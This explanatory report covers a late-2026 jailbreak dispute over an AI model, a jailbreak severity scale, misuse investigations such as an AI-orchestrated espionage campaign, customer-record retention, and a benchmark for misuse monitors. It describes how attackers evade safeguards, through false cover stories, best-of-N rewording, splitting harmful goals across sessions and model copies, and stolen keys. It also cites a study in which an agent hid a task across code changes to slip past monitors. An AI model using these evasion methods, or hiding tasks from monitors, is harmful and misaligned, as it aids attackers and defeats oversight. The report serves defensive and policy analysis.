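Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its staff working alongside government testers. The company will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its fixes for independent testing, and show officials its threat reports before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide security standard. The promise to notify officials bears most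 directly on what went wrong in June, when they apparently learned of the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic set no deadlines or amounts for any of these commitments.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. Anthropic had begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early version soon after Fable's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a finding on four measures.

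| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many different attack tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
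| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

A finding with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the reviewers add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They may raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the finding became more dangerous when combined with others.

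The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to, for example, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

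Discoverability can instead raise a score over time. A technique gets no points for discoverability while one trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets full points once somebody posts it online. A rating is therefore valid only as of the day reviewers make it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would stop at the first measure and rate CJS-0. But the scale alone could not have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain itself. Resilient Cyber points out that a scale controlled by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that maintains security standards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and try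 it on other companies' models. CNAS would also score "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long agent task. This seems a useful addition, since an agent can do far more damage than a single reply.

Anthropic learns of flaws partly through bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a round for invited researchers only, so that staff could respond to submissions promptly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a standing programme for finding universal jailbreaks. After the June shutdown, the company opened another programme for reporting potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, hosted on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

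### Lessons from ordinary software flaws

The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS is useful as a common language but a poor guide to what to fix first, because a severity score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

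The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, acted on this criticism two days before the Fable order. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that federal agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS. They now consider, among other things, whether a system is publicly reachable and whether attackers are known to have used the flaw. Jailbreaks need similar context. One that works on a customer-service chatbot matters less than one that works on an agent with access to a company's live systems, but the four CJS measures do not cover that difference.

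CISA also tells agencies to check whether an intruder has already got in when they patch the most serious flaws. The equivalent for an AI company is to search its stored logs for earlier uses of a jailbreak, because retraining a classifier does not affect answers an attacker already has.

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it and publish afterwards, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Amazon began this way by telling Anthropic. But nobody had agreed how much time Anthropic should get or who would settle a dispute about severity, and the order came within three days of Fable's release.

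The comparison is weakest at the repair stage. A good software patch removes a specific flaw, so the same attack fails every time. A retrained classifier only makes success less likely. If a share *p* of attempts gets through and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The real risk should be lower, because Anthropic's block rate is above 99%, some of the answers that get through are of little use, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But the block rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a new technique could succeed much more often.

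Resilient Cyber also describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not address how long the next jailbreak will take to find, and a better filter can increase that time. Anthropic can also update classifiers for all its users at once, an advantage over patches, which protect only the people who install them.

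### The argument over the order

The case for acting fast starts with Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos's hacking skills. Only the filters kept Fable's users from using those skills. If the filters had failed badly, a foreign intelligence service could have exploited the failure long before experts finished studying it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

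Officials also responded to the complaint that other models have jailbreaks. CNAS notes that in April, British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. But an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and a jailbreak does matter more when the model is more dangerous.

An export rule was still a poor tool for this job, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a British hospital. It led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the rule.

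Its legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, then applied it to nearly all foreigners. A deemed export also requires the "release" of technology, and Fable users receive answers without seeing the model's parameters or source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the program as a deemed export.

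At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks objected to the government making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process set out in law.

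A pause of a few days was defensible while nobody knew how serious the jailbreak was. It is much harder to justify 18 days of controls over results that weaker models could reproduce. A law could allow the government to suspend a model just as quickly, but require it to show its evidence within days or let the model return. For now, developers share new models with the government under a voluntary framework, but Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

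## Finding cyberattackers among account holders

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak they had found in Fable. Attackers keep such discoveries to themselves, so a provider has to look for the attackers among its own customers. A threat-intelligence team does this by studying how particular people misuse the provider's models. A filter checks one exchange in moments, whereas an investigator on the team may spend days on one customer and can look at everything the customer's accounts have done.

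### How an investigation runs

Many investigations start with an automated flag. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one that began in May 2026, when a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that provided covert access to AI models for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

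Other investigations start with a tip. The same report covers nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic learned of two of them from outsiders, one from a research project that tracks Russia's Wagner Group and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned group returning to its own service.

The investigators then group related accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news, so banning one of them would have achieved little. Investigators link accounts through shared servers, reused templates and similar habits. Some of these links are weak on their own. For example, thousands of unrelated people may use the same address of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

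Human investigators have to work out who is behind a group of accounts and what those users want, by reading the conversations and comparing them with public records. Users sometimes reveal who they work for. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers in conversation with Claude. Where the evidence is thinner, Anthropic states how confident it is. For example, it has only "low confidence" that one China-based operator was a contractor and not a state agency.

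The company then bans the accounts and, where appropriate, warns victims, the authorities and other AI companies. It also uses the case to write new detection rules that flag the same pattern of behaviour if the group comes back, as groups often do. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days of the bans, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

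### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

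The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate copies of the model so that no copy saw the whole plan. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, the accounts sent several requests a second, which no person could do by hand.

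Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so it is impossible to say how long it had already been running. The report says only that the cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch their campaign, and that Claude kept track of some operations over several days.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It doesn't define a unit of work, so the percentage is rough, and choosing a target counts no more than any other task.

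The model also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Some outsiders doubted the story. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that defenders could look for in their own systems. That complaint still holds, and because the report also names no victims, its account depends almost entirely on Anthropic's own records.

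Tentler's doubt looks much weaker a year later. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, a lone activist and a group that included two Chinese undergraduates all running attacks in a similar way. It also published technical traces for several of these cases. In July, Microsoft had described part of one of them, a Russian operation that stole data through hotel Wi-Fi.

After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Such changes can also affect real security testers, which the attackers had pretended to be. This is one reason Anthropic now offers testers vetted access. The company has not said how many legitimate users the bans or the new classifiers affected.

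### Cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted over nine months in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

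The users in these cases worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is encouraging for the filters on Fable, but the public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of the period, and few organisations had access to Mythos. The behaviour of people whom the filters blocked is better evidence. After being blocked, staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and switched to copying Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

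CyberScoop, a trade publication, summed up the report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. This makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a well-funded team, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable.

Two of the cases are especially useful for understanding detection. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist got inside at least 14. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that connect a customer's software to the model. The activist switched between keys, and each key's traffic also contained the real owner's requests.

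Checks on the account are of little help when an attacker uses a stolen key, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Investigators have to notice that some requests do not fit with the rest. Cancelling the key stops the attacker but may also interrupt the owner's service. In one case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

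The other case, which Anthropic lists under surveillance, involved an Iranian user who built malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. The user worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into harmless-looking pieces of web development and spread them over later, shorter sessions.

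This user exploited the same weakness as the 2025 spies, but with patience instead of elaborate software. To catch such a project, the provider has to connect the sessions, so it must still have records of them.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Individual cases show what is possible, but not what most attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample leaves out some of the cyber accounts banned that year.

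They extracted every attack technique from a summary of each account's activity and matched each one to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

| What the account holder used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
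| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one compromised computer to others | 6.5% |

Most of these account holders used the model to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to navigate a victim's network. About 80% used Claude Code, so using an agent rather than a chatbot is a weak indicator of how dangerous someone is.

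The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 with three components:

risk score = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. If someone builds working malware with the model's help but has no known victim, the case would score zero for lack of impact. Adding the components keeps such cases visible, but the resulting score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

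Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. A monitor that only counted techniques would have ranked the group with dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because its software let the model connect the stages of an attack and carry them out with little supervision.

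The strongest marker of high risk was moving between computers inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used the model for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may account for part of this gap, because an attacker who gets that far is likely to score higher for impact. This marker is still useful for detection, and Anthropic has extended its classifiers and activation probes to cover the behaviour of high-scoring accounts.

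In the study, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

In principle, better detection could explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share of attackers caught. Suppose a service has 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones. In the first half of the year, the provider catches 400 low-risk and 200 higher-risk attackers, so the higher-risk share is 33%. It then improves its tools for finding higher-risk attackers. In the second half, it catches 400 and 510, and the share rises to 56%, even though the attackers using the service are the same.

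The researchers have some evidence against this explanation. The mix of techniques also moved towards work inside victims' networks. Searching for user accounts became 8.9% more common, while developing tools became 12% less common. But these figures come from the same banned accounts, so a change in detection could have affected them too.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), which brings together several cases, notes that attackers rarely keep to one platform. They combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models for different stages of an operation. A provider can therefore see only a few harmless-looking steps while the attacker uses another company's model for the rest.

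OpenAI has since published reports on single cases, most of them about matters other than hacking. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-written social media posts led to a much larger operation built around a fake think tank. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, concerns an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 accounts were involved, too many for investigators to treat each as a separate case.

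In October, OpenAI banned Russian and Iranian groups that worked behind front organisations. The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group using its models to write propaganda. An investigator could learn a lot from the internal reports, but a classifier trained only to recognise propaganda could easily have missed these users.

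Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers the misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. According to its title, the activity of AI agents in attacks has crossed "a significant threshold". The accompanying announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes a shift to autonomous attacks and promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini against them.

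The three companies broadly agree that attackers now give more of the work to AI agents or spread it across several tools. This makes the trend more believable, particularly because Google can observe attacks that did not involve its own model. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and all three sell AI for defence as well as general use. Their reports are good evidence of attackers' methods but much weaker evidence of how many attackers there are.

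### The attackers nobody found

A lack of flags can mean that a service has no attackers or that its monitor has stopped working. The ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company changed its earlier risk rating as a result.

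One way to estimate what a monitor misses comes from ecology, where researchers count animals they cannot see by catching them twice. If one method finds *A* attackers, a second independent method finds *B*, and *C* attackers appear in both groups, the estimated total is:

total = *A* × *B* / *C*

Suppose automated flags identify 200 attackers and outside tips identify 50, with 20 found by both. The estimated total is 500. The provider knows of 230, so about 270 remain undetected. In practice, the estimate would probably be too low, because attackers careful enough to avoid the flags are also less likely to attract a tip. Anthropic's reports do not give the overlap between its methods, so outsiders cannot make this rough calculation.

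Anthropic has also searched a whole group of users without waiting for classifiers to flag them. It examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. A search like this can find cases that the classifiers missed, and it shows how much of the group's work is harmless. But it covers only users already known or suspected to be connected to those institutions.

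Providers can't see some attackers because they use open-weight models or services with zero data retention. The life scientists' platform used a service with zero data retention. It also had its own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

The harm that the bans prevented is even harder to measure, because it depends on what the attackers would have done otherwise. In May, Google reported finding an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and said it believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said that its discovery "may have prevented" this. The 2025 espionage group had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic closed the group's accounts, and Anthropic cannot know how many more the group would have reached.

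A ban can come too late to have much effect. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, so the consultant lost Claude's help with further engineering. The ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with a local AI model.

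## The dispute over keeping customer records

A provider needs records of earlier sessions to connect the pieces of a project like the Iranian user's, but many businesses had bought AI services on the promise of zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise for its strongest models. Two months later OpenAI announced a way to keep the promise.

### How weak evidence adds up

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses the term "decomposition attack" for splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters, a user asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Many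 engineers ask both questions for good reasons.

Suppose a service has one attacker for every 100,000 ordinary users, and a user sends a type of request that is twice as common in attackers' traffic as in everyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the request doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, from 1:100,000 to 1:50,000. A sensible filter lets the request through, because blocking every such request would stop 50,000 ordinary users for each attacker.

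Now suppose the provider can link several exchanges to the same user. If each is equally suspicious and independent of the others, each one doubles the odds again:

odds after *n* exchanges = starting odds × 2^*n*

Seventeen exchanges, none more suspicious than the first, multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 131,072, to about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance. Three more like them would raise the odds to about 10 to 1.

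However, the requests may not be independent. An engineer testing her employer's defences may send seventeen suspicious requests in a morning because they all belong to the same job, so after the first, the others add much less information. A monitor that treated them as independent would wrongly flag many security engineers. If the seventeen together carry only as much information as five independent ones, the odds reach just 32 to 100,000, or about 1 in 3,000. If the last sixteen follow automatically from the first, the odds stay at 2 to 100,000.

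Attackers can also lower the odds by adding requests more typical of ordinary users. Pramod and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found that mixing harmless tasks into a split-up attack made it harder to recognise.

The calculation needs only one number per user, so a provider could in principle keep a running score and delete the text. But the provider could not then check whether seventeen exchanges were parts of one job, or rescore old exchanges after learning of a new kind of attack. It would also have little evidence for deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person.

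One compromise is for analysts to work from summaries. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without personal details and then groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions of the groups without needing to read the conversations. This works well for learning how people use a model, and it can expose a network of accounts doing the same thing. It is less suited to finding a lone attacker, whose conversations may be too unusual to group with others.

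### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June, the day it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers a Mythos-class model. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule was aimed at businesses with zero data retention, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that it overrode their agreements.

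By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

The company gave two examples of what it hoped to find: best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through, and long campaigns of espionage or extortion. It later mentioned stolen keys as well. The general argument for keeping records is sound, but it doesn't justify any particular number of days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days specifically. The Iranian user's later, shorter sessions suggest that a patient attacker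 could outlast any fixed retention period.

Customers mostly accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that adds another company to store sensitive data must notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's reviewers lack the authorization that a bank's compliance staff have to read such material.

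In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. It nevertheless called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it promised would connect related exchanges without letting its staff read them. At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which leaves the records with the customer. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a retreat under pressure from customers. The Stack reported more precisely that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems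 can monitor, but they choose where. OpenAI's preview probably added to the pressure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because eight members of a financial-sector security group had already spent months helping Anthropic design EFS.

EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the start of its public beta on 24 November. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. So within a month of calling retention essential, Anthropic waived it for some of its largest customers with no replacement in place. The exception is reasonable as far as deliberate misuse by customers goes, since a well-known bank is unlikely to be running a spying campaign. But someone who stole the bank's key would have been harder to detect during those months.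 All other organisations remain under the 30-day rule.

### How the two systems work

If a bank's programmers use Claude under EFS, each exchange goes into the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a key. When it finds a pattern, it alerts the bank, whose security team reads the conversations and decides what happened.

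Under PSP, the first steps are much the same, but when the software finds something, it sends two messages. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option | The customer's own storage, or OpenAI's servers |
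| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| What the software looks for | Cyber and biological misuse; stolen keys; patterns across sessions and accounts | Misuse across related exchanges; agents that go beyond their instructions |
| Who receives a flag | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity |
| Who may read the content | The customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic required | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
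| Who can cut off access | Anthropic, whose enforcement continues at least under the interim terms | OpenAI, on the basis of the signal |

OpenAI's promise has one legal exception. The company's staff still review images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, whatever arrangement the customer has.

Neither system changes what the model will answer. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who store their own records pay their cloud provider for storage and for each time the software reads the records. They also need people to deal with the alerts. A large bank already has a security team on duty at night, but a small law firm probably doesn't have one.

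In the version that stores records on its own servers, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, according to its developer documentation. This applies to at least two of its programming interfaces. Sampling reduces how much private text is stored, but a split-up attack consists of requests that no filter flagged, so the sample may include only some of them. If it held eight of the seventeen exchanges in the earlier example, the odds of an attack would be 256 to 100,000, or about 1 in 390, and the attacker would look like an ordinary user.

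Customers also have to trust that the software does only what OpenAI says. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade site CBINEWS that the design is feasible and the difficulty is verifying it (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation refers readers to an appendix of that paper for details on the version that runs on OpenAI's servers.

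In a talk in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali names some tools that could make verification possible. Confidential computing processes data in a part of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot read, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges. A customer who has checked one version of a monitor has to check again after each change, and the provider may want to change it within hours of learning about a new jailbreak.

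### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief or a single dishonest employee. A bank, for example, knows whether a programmer should be testing its payment system, while Anthropic can only guess. The bank can also cancel a stolen key at once.

EFS works badly if the customer is the attacker. If the operator of the covert platform for life scientists had used EFS, a flag about biological misuse would have gone to that operator, who would have ignored it and might even have learned from it which requests to disguise next time.

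Anthropic has some protection against this. It chooses which customers may avoid storing data with it, and a front company should have more trouble qualifying than a bank like Wells Fargo. Its live classifiers also still check each exchange. *Covered Models* allows Anthropic to withdraw the interim zero-retention arrangement, "including in response to misuse". But Anthropic first has to learn of the misuse, and a split-up attack is designed to get past the live classifiers. For such attacks, EFS depends heavily on Anthropic choosing honest customers at the start. Sending Anthropic a copy of the most serious flags, without the conversations, would reduce that dependence.

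That is roughly what OpenAI does, so it can act against a dishonest customer without the customer's help, but it has to act on weak evidence. At odds of 1.3 to 1, about 43% of the users it cut off would be innocent. An investigator could normally settle many of these cases by reading the conversations, but OpenAI's staff will see only a category and a severity rating. They can wait for stronger evidence while a real attacker carries on, or suspend the account and leave the customer to appeal. An innocent law firm might then have to choose between losing the service and showing OpenAI its clients' secrets.

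OpenAI also has a stronger power, called Safety Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can end zero data retention for a particular customer on particular models. Its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. Honest customers deserve that notice, but it also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop or move to another provider.

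Both systems also reduce what providers can learn about the attackers they catch. Anthropic's investigators identified the Iranian propaganda staff by reading their conversations. With only a category and a severity rating, OpenAI could ban the same users but would probably never find out who they were.

An attacker who signs up as several customers is even harder to catch. If each of the Iranian user's 16 organisations had kept its own records, no single set of records would have covered the whole project. OpenAI could still have noticed 16 similar alerts, but only if each part of the work had been suspicious enough to trigger one.

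### How early monitors notice harm

Keeping records only helps if software can recognise an attack that is split across several requests. Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 that tests this with about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. One track contains decomposition attacks, in which the user divides each of 582 harmful goals into three to thirteen requests. The other track contains prompt injections.

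The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, checking whether and when each one first raised a flag. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68, because an earlier flag could interrupt work that is not yet harmful and a later one comes after the data has been sent.

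The results below are for monitors built on one open-weight model, Gemma 4. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts and chose the threshold that gave the best result in each column.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up attacks flagged | Split-up attacks flagged in time window | Injections flagged | Injections flagged in time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from the current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
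| The combined intent of the tasks, from the conversation so far | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's action, from the conversation so far | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages that a first model picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Comparing the first and third rows gives the best evidence here for keeping context. Both monitors evaluate the agent's action, but the one with access to the earlier conversation misses 6% of split-up attacks, while the other misses 22%. This supports the 30-day rule only indirectly, because each transcript is a single conversation and the monitors never had to work out which accounts belonged together.

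Giving a monitor more history is not enough by itself. The monitor that looked for the combined intent of the tasks was useless against injections, and flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest setting. Pramod and colleagues also cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed it. The only one that caught it kept track of the growing suspicion, as the running odds do.

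The best monitor placed its first flag in the window in only half of the split-up attacks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag may be welcome if it prompts a person to check, but it is a nuisance if it halts the agent. When the researchers also counted flags in the four messages before the window, the scores of the five monitors they show rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

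These figures probably overstate the monitors' performance. One model wrote all the agents' replies and invented the output of their tools, and nobody adapted the attacks to avoid detection. The figures also allow a high false-positive rate. For the service described in the first section, which has 10 million sessions a day, a 10% false-positive rate would mean a million false flags a day, and fewer than 1 flag in 10,000 would be correct.

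The researchers then made 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at some point. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies on most of the models tested, far above the 10% allowance. The monitor that judged the combined intent of the tasks gave most refusals suspicion scores between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, although the agent had just refused to do any harm.

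Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors. They are errors for a monitor that halts agents, because the model has already refused the request and the customer's security team gets another alert to check. But for a monitor that looks for attackers, a refused request is evidence about the person who made it. The Iranian user's openly malicious requests, most of which Claude refused, revealed more about the project than the harmless-looking web development did.

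## Restricted access to the strongest cyber models

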